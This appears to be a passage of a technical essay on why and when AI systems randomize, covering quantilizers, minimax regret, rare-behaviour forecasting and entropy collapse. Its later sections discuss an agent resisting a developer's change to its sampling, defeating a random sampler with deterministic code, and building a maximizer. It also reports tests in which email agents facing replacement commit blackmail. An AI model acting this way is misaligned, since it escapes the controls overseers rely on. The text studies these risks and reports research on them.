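| 1 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.451 |
| 100 | 0.484 |
| 1,000 | 0.495 |

With 1,000 tickets, even an agent that gives no weight to the mixture as a whole prefers flipping a coin for each ticket to taking a known 49% chance, as long as its utility is proportional to its winnings. An agent that controls all the tickets can split them evenly instead of flipping coins. The coins are useful when separate people or programs each make one choice and cannot coordinate.

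### Different treatments for similar people

The economist Charles Manski argues in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2009) that a planner who does not know which treatment is best may want to give different treatments to people who look identical to her. He uses the minimax regret criterion, under which the planner makes her largest possible regret as small as she can. The regret of a choice is how much worse it does than the best choice for the true state of the world.

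Suppose the standard treatment cures 50% of patients, and a new one cures somewhere between 30% and 80%. The planner gives the new treatment to a share f of the patients. If it cures 80%, her regret is 30(1 − f) percentage points, because the remaining patients missed out on the better treatment. If it cures 30%, her regret is 20f points. Her maximum regret is lowest when these two amounts are equal, which happens at f = 60%, where both are 12 points. Her maximum regret would be 20 points if she gave everyone the new treatment, and 30 if she gave everyone the standard one.

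In general, if the new treatment might be better by up to M or worse by up to L, the planner gives it to a share M/(L + M) of the population, which is strictly between 0 and 1 when both M and L are positive. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, states that when it is ambiguous whether a status quo or an innovation is better, the minimax-regret allocation always splits the population, unless fixed costs are large or there is an ethical objection to splitting. The 2009 article finds split allocations in a large class of more complicated problems, including some in which one person's treatment affects other people.

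Minimax regret is a different rule from maxmin expected utility. The 60% split cures only 38% of patients if the new treatment is bad, while the standard treatment always cures 50%. The split is therefore not protective, and a maxmin planner would give everyone the standard treatment. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies problems in which even unlimited data would not settle which treatment is better, and finds that maxmin planners keep the status quo whatever the data. It also proves that every decision rule in these problems is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. A planner who splits the patients therefore has to defend her concern with regret, because admissibility is a weaker standard that excludes no rule here.

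Manski's result for the static case takes the range of possible cure rates as given. According to *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023), when the planner works from trial data, the rule that minimizes her worst expected regret may split the population or give everyone the same treatment. Squaring the regret before averaging, which gives large regrets extra weight, leads to a split even when enough data would show which treatment is better.

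Splitting patients between treatments also lets a planner learn how good the new treatment is, which she never finds out if she gives everyone the standard one. In Manski's adaptive version, she treats a series of groups, doing as well as she can for each with what she knows at the time. If she learns from the first group that the new treatment cures 70%, she gives it to everyone in the next group. If she instead kept drawing with the original probabilities, 40% of later patients would get the worse treatment.

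Some people may object to unequal treatment in itself, an issue that Manski's (2025) chapter *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* also discusses. Under random assignment, people are treated differently even though they all had the same chance of receiving each treatment. The planner could instead make a single draw and give everyone the same treatment, but that would again be an all-or-nothing bet.

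### When one bad draw is enough

Fresh draws have an advantage only if losses add up and are survivable. Suppose instead that one action in 1,000 is ruinous, and nobody knows which. One policy makes a fresh draw each time, with every action equally likely, while another draws once and repeats that action.

| Number of actions taken | Chance of ruin, fresh draws | Chance of ruin, one draw repeated | Expected number of ruinous acts, either policy |
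|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.1% | 10 |

After 1,000 actions, the expected number of ruinous acts is 1 under both policies. Fresh draws usually produce zero, one or two such acts, while a single draw has a 0.1% chance of producing 1,000 and otherwise produces none. If the first ruinous act ends everything, the other 999 make no difference, so the single draw is far safer.

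No policy can guarantee a chance of ruin below 0.1%. For any policy, the chances that it ever takes each of the 1,000 actions add up to the expected number of different actions it takes, which is at least 1. At least one action therefore has a 0.1% or greater chance of being taken, and that action may be the ruinous one. Drawing once achieves this minimum. Drawing afresh each time takes about 632 different actions in 1,000 attempts, so the chance of ruin is about 63%.

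The single draw still has to be random, because if the designer picks the action by a fixed rule, ruin is certain in the worst case. Randomness therefore protects the designer on the first draw, but each further draw reduces that protection.

Many systems lie between these extremes, because they can survive a few losses but not many. The next table gives the chance that 1,000 actions cause more losses than the system can survive:

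| Losses the system can survive | Fresh draws | One draw repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| 10 | about 1 in 100 million | 0.1% |

A firm that can absorb five bad trades should make a new random draw for each trade, but a firm that would go bankrupt after the first bad trade should not. Both firms might use policies with the same probabilities and the same expected loss.

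A deployed language model can follow the cautious policy only in part. A developer can store an answer and reuse it when someone repeats a question, but most questions are new and need a new answer.

### Using a quantilizer repeatedly

MIRI notes that Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The single-use guarantee depends on the quantilizer taking any action at most 1/q times as often as the reference policy does. If the quantilizer draws separately at each of n steps, it can produce a given sequence of actions up to (1/q)ⁿ times as often as the reference policy. With q = 10% and six steps, the limit is a million times.

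Sampling a policy many times preserves the protection if each hidden cost belongs to a single action and the costs add up, because the expected total is still at most 1/q times the reference policy's. The protection can fail when the cost comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a bookkeeper pays each invoice early with a probability of 10%, and early payments score highest because they earn a discount. One early payment is harmless, but six in a row empty the account. The bookkeeper pays all six early in an average of one out of a million runs of six invoices. A quantilizer with q = 10% that draws separately for each invoice pays all of them early, so it empties the account every time.

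The designer can restore the guarantee by ranking whole plans for the six invoices and drawing from the best 10%. The quantilizer then empties the account at most 10 times in a million. But it pays only about 2.2 of the six invoices early on average, so it earns much less in discounts. Ranking whole plans also requires the designer to know in advance which decisions belong together.

Even when the limit of 1/q still holds over repeated actions, it may allow a high chance of ruin. Suppose the reference policy takes a ruinous action once in a million times, and a quantilizer with q = 1% takes it once in 10,000 times, as the limit allows. Over 10,000 actions, the reference policy's chance of ruin is about 1%, and the quantilizer's is about 63%.

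KL-regularized policies have the same problem. At β = 2, the earlier limit of 7.4 times holds for an answer of any length if the whole answer earns a single reward between 0 and 1. If each of ten steps earns its own reward between 0 and 1, the limit for the whole sequence is 7.4 to the power 10, or nearly 500 million times.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas users send billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate from a small test what will happen with many more queries. For each query they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. If the model answers n queries once each, and query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once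 is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ)

If each query has an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing the output an attacker wants, a million queries have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once. Jones and colleagues found that this overall chance can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability. An attacker can therefore succeed by asking often enough. If the model always chose the most likely token, repeating a query would only produce the same answer.

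Much of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test may miss the worst of them. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the test results. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), fit a line to the ten highest scores, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. They use a line because, according to extreme-value theory, the highest scores should rise linearly with the log of the number of queries under fairly general conditions.

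Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of e⁻⁹ (0.012%) and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of e⁻⁶ (0.25%). Ten times as many queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of e⁻⁴ (1.8%), and the worst in 100,000 will have a probability of about 7%.

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a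 simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. These tests tracked the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation but excludes answers that give the same information in other words.

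They also tested for unwanted actions without an attacker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 sets of instructions from a supposed developer. Forecasts of the highest probability of an unwanted choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 on questions where none of the tested instructions had made the unwanted choice more likely than not, the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

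The method assumes that later queries resemble those in the test, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new uses for it. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, for instance from 100 queries to 90,000. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to extend to billions of queries, but checking this would have been too expensive.

### When fresh draws correct a mistake

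Fresh draws are dangerous because they make a rare action more likely to turn up at least once, but this also makes them useful for finding a rare good action. If one action in 1,000 solves a problem and failed attempts do little harm, 1,000 fresh draws have a 63% chance of including it, while a single draw repeated 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* demonstrates this with an agent that labels pictures of clothes, losing a point for each wrong guess and guessing again until it is right. A standard training method produced a deterministic policy, which was optimal on the training pictures because the agent had learned their labels. On a new picture, it either guessed correctly the first time or repeated the same wrong guess at every step. Two variants that behaved identically in training did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first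 mistake, and the other worked down its list of labels from most to least likely.

Suppose the agent thinks a picture is a shirt with 90% probability and a coat with 10%. If it cannot remember earlier guesses and says "shirt" with probability s each time, it makes 1/s − 1 wrong guesses on average when the picture is a shirt, and 1/(1 − s) − 1 when it is a coat. Its options compare as follows:

| Way of guessing | Expected number of wrong guesses |
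|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | No limit, because it never finishes if the picture is a coat |
| "Shirt" 50% of the time | 1.0 |
| "Shirt" 90% of the time | 1.0 |
| "Shirt" 75% of the time | 0.6 |
| "Shirt" first, then "coat" | 0.1 |

The best policy without memory chooses each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right, which gives 75% and 25% here. It chooses the coat more often than its 10% chance of being right because the penalty for never trying the right label is so large. But an agent that remembers its guesses does better by ruling out labels it has tried, and it doesn't need to randomize. Randomizing makes up for missing memory here, as it did for the driver who could not remember earlier stop signs.

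An agent can have this reason to randomize without being ambiguity averse. It has a single probability for each label and maximizes its expected score. The linearity argument does not apply because a policy without memory has to use the same probabilities at every step, and the expected number of wrong guesses is not linear in those probabilities.

The paper's own training method bases the agent's randomness on its uncertainty. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training situations and penalizes them for disagreeing. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability any of the four gives it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Where the four still prefer different actions, the combined policy keeps trying all of them.

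In four video games with 200 training levels each, the combined policy beat PPO with an entropy bonus on new levels in three games and roughly matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO got worse on new levels during training until it did worse than the random policy it started from, while the combined policy avoided this decline. Four policies trained without the disagreement penalty also beat PPO in the maze game, but by less, so having several policies does not explain the whole gain.

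## When does the reason for the randomness matter for safety?

Two agents that give each action the same probability in the same situations carry the same risk, whatever their reasons for randomizing. The reason matters when circumstances change, because it helps predict what the agent will do then. For example, a man who carries an umbrella to stay dry and a man who carries one to lean on will both bring it on a rainy day, but only the second will bring it on a sunny day.

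### Five changes

Suppose two agents choose between actions with rewards 1 and 0, with an even reference policy and β = 2. Both take the better action 88.1% of the time. The hedging agent sometimes takes the worse action because the rewards might be wrong, while the inattentive agent treats the rewards as correct but incurs a penalty of 0.5 units of reward per nat of precision.

The table shows how often each agent takes the higher-scoring action after each change, with its expected reward in brackets. In every row except the second, the reward is the worst case over the original robust set. Before the changes, that worst case was 0.717 for both agents.

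| Change | Hedging agent | Inattentive agent | Safer agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision costs half as much | 88.1% (0.717) | 98.2% (0.680) | Hedging | Follows from the models |
| Both learn that the rewards are right | 100% (1) | 88.1% (0.881) | Hedging, if the lesson is true | Follows from the models |
| A developer halves the sampling temperature | 98.2% (0.680) | 98.2% (0.680) | Neither | Follows from the models; any resistance is conjecture |
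| The agent controls its own sampling | 88.1% (0.717) | 100% (0.653) | Hedging | Follows if control is free and the noise is in the sampling; conjecture for trained systems |
| The agent gets a trustworthy random device | 88.1% (0.717) | 88.1% (0.717) | Neither, unless the agent's own sampling is flawed | Follows from the models |

When the cost of precision falls, the inattentive agent chooses more precisely. This result does not depend on the softmax formula. Fudenberg and colleagues compare agents with the same utility function but different costs of precision. They prove that one agent picks the better of two options at least as often as another if and only if its marginal cost of shifting probability to the better option is never higher. The hedging agent's choice is already as precise as it wants, so a lower cost of precision does not change that choice.

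The inattentive agent's extra accuracy helps if the rewards are right, raising its expected reward from 0.881 to 0.982, but it removes some of the protection that randomness provided if they are wrong. Better hardware and search methods make precision easier to achieve, so this kind of protection may shrink without anyone deciding to remove it. This is conjecture, because developers may use the gains to take on harder tasks instead.

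Reassurance about the rewards raises β in the softmax formula, but only for the hedging agent. Reducing the effort that precision takes has the same effect on the inattentive agent alone. If the reassurance comes from a flawed test, the hedging agent stops randomizing while it still needs the protection.

If both agents learn that the errors could be twice as large, again only the hedging agent changes its behavior. It takes the higher-scoring action 73.1% of the time, which guarantees 0.620. The inattentive agent still takes that action 88.1% of the time, which now guarantees only 0.553.

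A lower sampling temperature changes both policies in the same way. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the usual formula, which divides the network's score for each token by the temperature before applying the softmax. Halving the temperature squares the odds, which here rise from about 7 to 1 to about 55 to 1. A developer can also distil the policy by training a second model to copy it. If the second model copies only the most likely action, the guarantee falls to 0.653 for both agents.

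The hedging agent loses 0.0635 by its own standard if the developer makes it deterministic, while the inattentive agent gains precision without extra attention. A hedging agent would therefore have a motive to prevent the change if it could, even if the developer had good reasons for it. We don't know whether a real system would act on such a motive.

An agent that trusts its rewards and controls its own sampling will switch the randomness off. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the problem that an expected-utility maximizer that sometimes takes worse actions has an incentive to rewrite itself to stop. The hedging agent keeps its randomness if it judges whole policies, because it then never wants to flip the coin again after seeing the result. Controlling the sampling would not help the commuter who misreads her timetable, because her mistakes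 happen when she reads it.

Researchers have begun to let language models or attached programs control sampling. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains a model to set its own temperature, using the same task reward that trains its answers, and reports better exploration and reasoning. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) adds a small adapter that reads the model's internal state and chooses how to sample each token. Both systems learn to use randomness where it raises the reward. If that reward contains the error the designer fears, the learned randomness need not protect against it. *Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (2026), which trains a separate agent to set the temperature of a fixed model, notes that success depends critically on how well the reward captures quality.

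A trustworthy random device is useful to a hedging agent whose own sampling is biased, such as the chatbot that said "red" 70% of the time. It doesn't help an inattentive agent, because a coin flip between two plans is never worth more than the better plan. Offering the device could therefore help a developer distinguish the two kinds of agent, though an agent that knew the purpose of the test might take the device without wanting it.

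### Whose ambiguity does the randomness hedge?

The hedging agent in the table has the doubt itself, but often only the designer does. A designer who suspects that a score leaves something out may add a KL penalty or have a program sample the outputs. The system she trains may have no doubts about the score, in which case the randomness is a hedge for her but, for the system, only an obstacle to a higher score.

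The same problem arises if the agent has doubts but they are smaller than the designer's. Suppose hedging against the errors the designer fears requires β = 2, but the agent's own doubts lead it to use β = 10. Left to itself, the agent takes the higher-scoring action 99.995% of the time. This guarantees 0.654 over the errors the designer fears, barely more than a deterministic policy does.

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* proposes making the agent itself doubt its score. An infrafunction ranks policies by their lowest expected reward over a set of possible utility functions. The agent believes that its score may be wrong and that it can never fully correct the score, but that the errors are limited in size under the reference policy. How the agent randomizes depends on the kind of limit it believes in.

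Suppose ten actions have scores from 1 to 10, and the reference policy takes each equally often. The errors may raise or lower the true reward. The table applies the post's theorem to three limits.

| Limit on the errors | Score 8 | Score 9 | Score 10 | Guaranteed reward | Guarantee from always taking the top action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size at most 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7.3 | 5 |
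| Root-mean-square size at most 1.18 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| No error larger than 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The first row is a quantilizer. The errors could total 5 and all fall on one action, so the agent spreads its choices evenly. A root-mean-square limit counts large errors more heavily, so a large error on one action is less of a threat, and the agent favours the actions with the highest scores. If every error is small, the agent gains nothing by randomizing. The post leaves open which doubts would produce a softmax, but the robust set that Brekelmans and colleagues describe is one answer.

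The post also proves that such an agent has no incentive to replace its infrafunction with another goal after seeing new evidence, as long as it updates the infrafunction in a particular way that depends on what it would have done if events had gone differently. If the agent would have served a utility function well in those other cases, it needs to focus less on that function in this one.

A commenter on the post objected that it assumes a limit on the errors, when most of the difficulty is in finding a reference policy for which that limit holds. If the limit holds, plans to build a harmful maximizer must be rare under the reference policy, so even an ordinary quantilizer would seldom choose one. The commenter expected most of the highest-scoring plans to involve creating new optimizers. Another commenter wondered what would happen if the reference policy built quantilizers and plain optimizers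 equally often, and saw no reason why a quantilizer would prefer to build quantilizers.

*Mild optimization*, a wiki page last edited in 2025, gives a more hopeful view of quantilizers. It contrasts them with a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough. Suppose a satisficer must paint one car pink with a probability of at least 95%. Building a maximizer to paint the car meets this standard, so the satisficer may do that. Although it doesn't object to its own limits, it has no reason to preserve them. According to the page, a quantilizer is not equally content to become a maximizer. This is plausible for an agent that fears the errors, but less clear for a program that merely draws from the top 1% of a list, since the list may contain plans to build a maximizer.

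An agent with doubts of its own brings other risks. The commenter who objected to the limit also pointed out that an agent that fears unfamiliar situations has an incentive to stop people from creating them. The agent may resolve its doubts before the designer resolves hers and stop randomizing while she still wants the protection.

Third, the agent might come to value the penalty itself. It would then keep its randomness, because the mixture scores 0.717 on the penalized objective and the deterministic policy scores 0.653. But it would keep randomizing even if it learned that the rewards were right. A designer cannot assume that training with a penalty produces such an agent. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learn a goal that earns high reward in training but not in new settings. An agent trained with a penalty might learn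 to seek the reward and treat the randomness as a nuisance.

### Is talk of motives idle?

A developer has good reasons to ignore the motives behind random choices. Motives do not enter the calculation of expected loss, and a developer often cannot infer them from choices alone. Fosgerau and colleagues note that the objective in their costly-attention models resembles one that economists use for ambiguity aversion. Prediction may not require knowing motives either. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) uses people's past choices to predict new ones across problems involving risk, time and ambiguity, without claiming to identify why any particular answer was random.

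A developer can also prevent the agent from changing the safeguard. A language model's temperature is normally a setting in the program that runs it, and the model cannot change it unless someone gives it access. On this view, securing the program is a better use of effort than worrying about whether the setting matches the model's preferences.

On the opposing view, a safeguard is fragile if the agent doesn't value it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, note that an agent that is part of its environment could in principle change its own source code if its actions are versatile enough. *Mild optimization* adds that an agent could leave its own code alone and build a second system that optimizes hard.

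An agent can get around a random sampler by writing deterministic code to make the choice. Suppose a company asks a language model to choose a supplier and samples its answers to keep the choice from being too predictable. The model could write a short script that ranks the suppliers and returns the top one. The script would return the same supplier on every run, even though sampling would vary its wording.

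Further training can also cancel the safeguard. If a developer doubles the temperature and training then doubles all the network's scores, the probabilities are the same as before. A fixed temperature therefore doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of randomness.

Much of this dispute depends on what counts as a policy. If a policy includes what the agent does in every possible situation, including those where it controls its own temperature or can build other systems, two agents with the same policy are equally risky, whatever their motives. But developers can test only a few of these situations and have to guess about the rest, and knowing the motive helps them guess. They could improve the guess by giving a system control of its temperature in a sealed test environment and seeing whether it keeps the randomness.

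### What training does to such limits

Entropy collapse can remove a model's randomness even when no one intends it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps of reinforcement learning. The method reinforces successful outputs, which concentrates probability on them.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) reports a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs with automatically checkable answers:

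R = −a exp(H) + b

R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. When a is positive, performance is highest at zero entropy, where it equals b − a. Under this formula, training for performance alone favours a deterministic policy.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models can keep improving without losing entropy, and that the relation between performance and entropy depends heavily on the task. It also finds that models that lose more entropy are less well calibrated, meaning their confidence is a poorer guide to how often they are right.

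*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that runs with lower entropy throughout training perform worse. But if two runs differ in entropy only in the last few steps, they perform about the same. Developers who preserve entropy to improve performance therefore have little reason to keep it in the finished model. A designer who wants entropy as a hedge against reward errors needs it most in the finished model, because that is the model people will use.

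None of these studies gave a model a reason to value its randomness. Experiments on other kinds of behaviour suggest that teaching a model reasons can affect how it behaves in new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents explained them by affordability, and the second's by American culture. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

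They also tested models as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. Teaching one model the reasons behind its rules and then training it on examples of good behaviour cut its rate of misconduct from 68% to 5%. Training it only on examples that included written reasoning left the rate at 48%. With another model, teaching the reasons first no longer gave an advantage when there were enough examples with written reasoning.

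*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from Anthropic. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation reduced misconduct in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Gains from better training data and from documents about the model's intended character lasted through later reinforcement learning.

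These results are evidence that the reasons taught in training make a difference, but they concern misconduct such as blackmail, so applying them to randomness is conjecture. The training pressure may also differ, because reinforcement learning directly rewards a more deterministic policy whenever it scores higher. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorize the principles in its training documents without adopting them. Similarly, a model could explain why it ought to randomize and still give the top-scoring answer every time.
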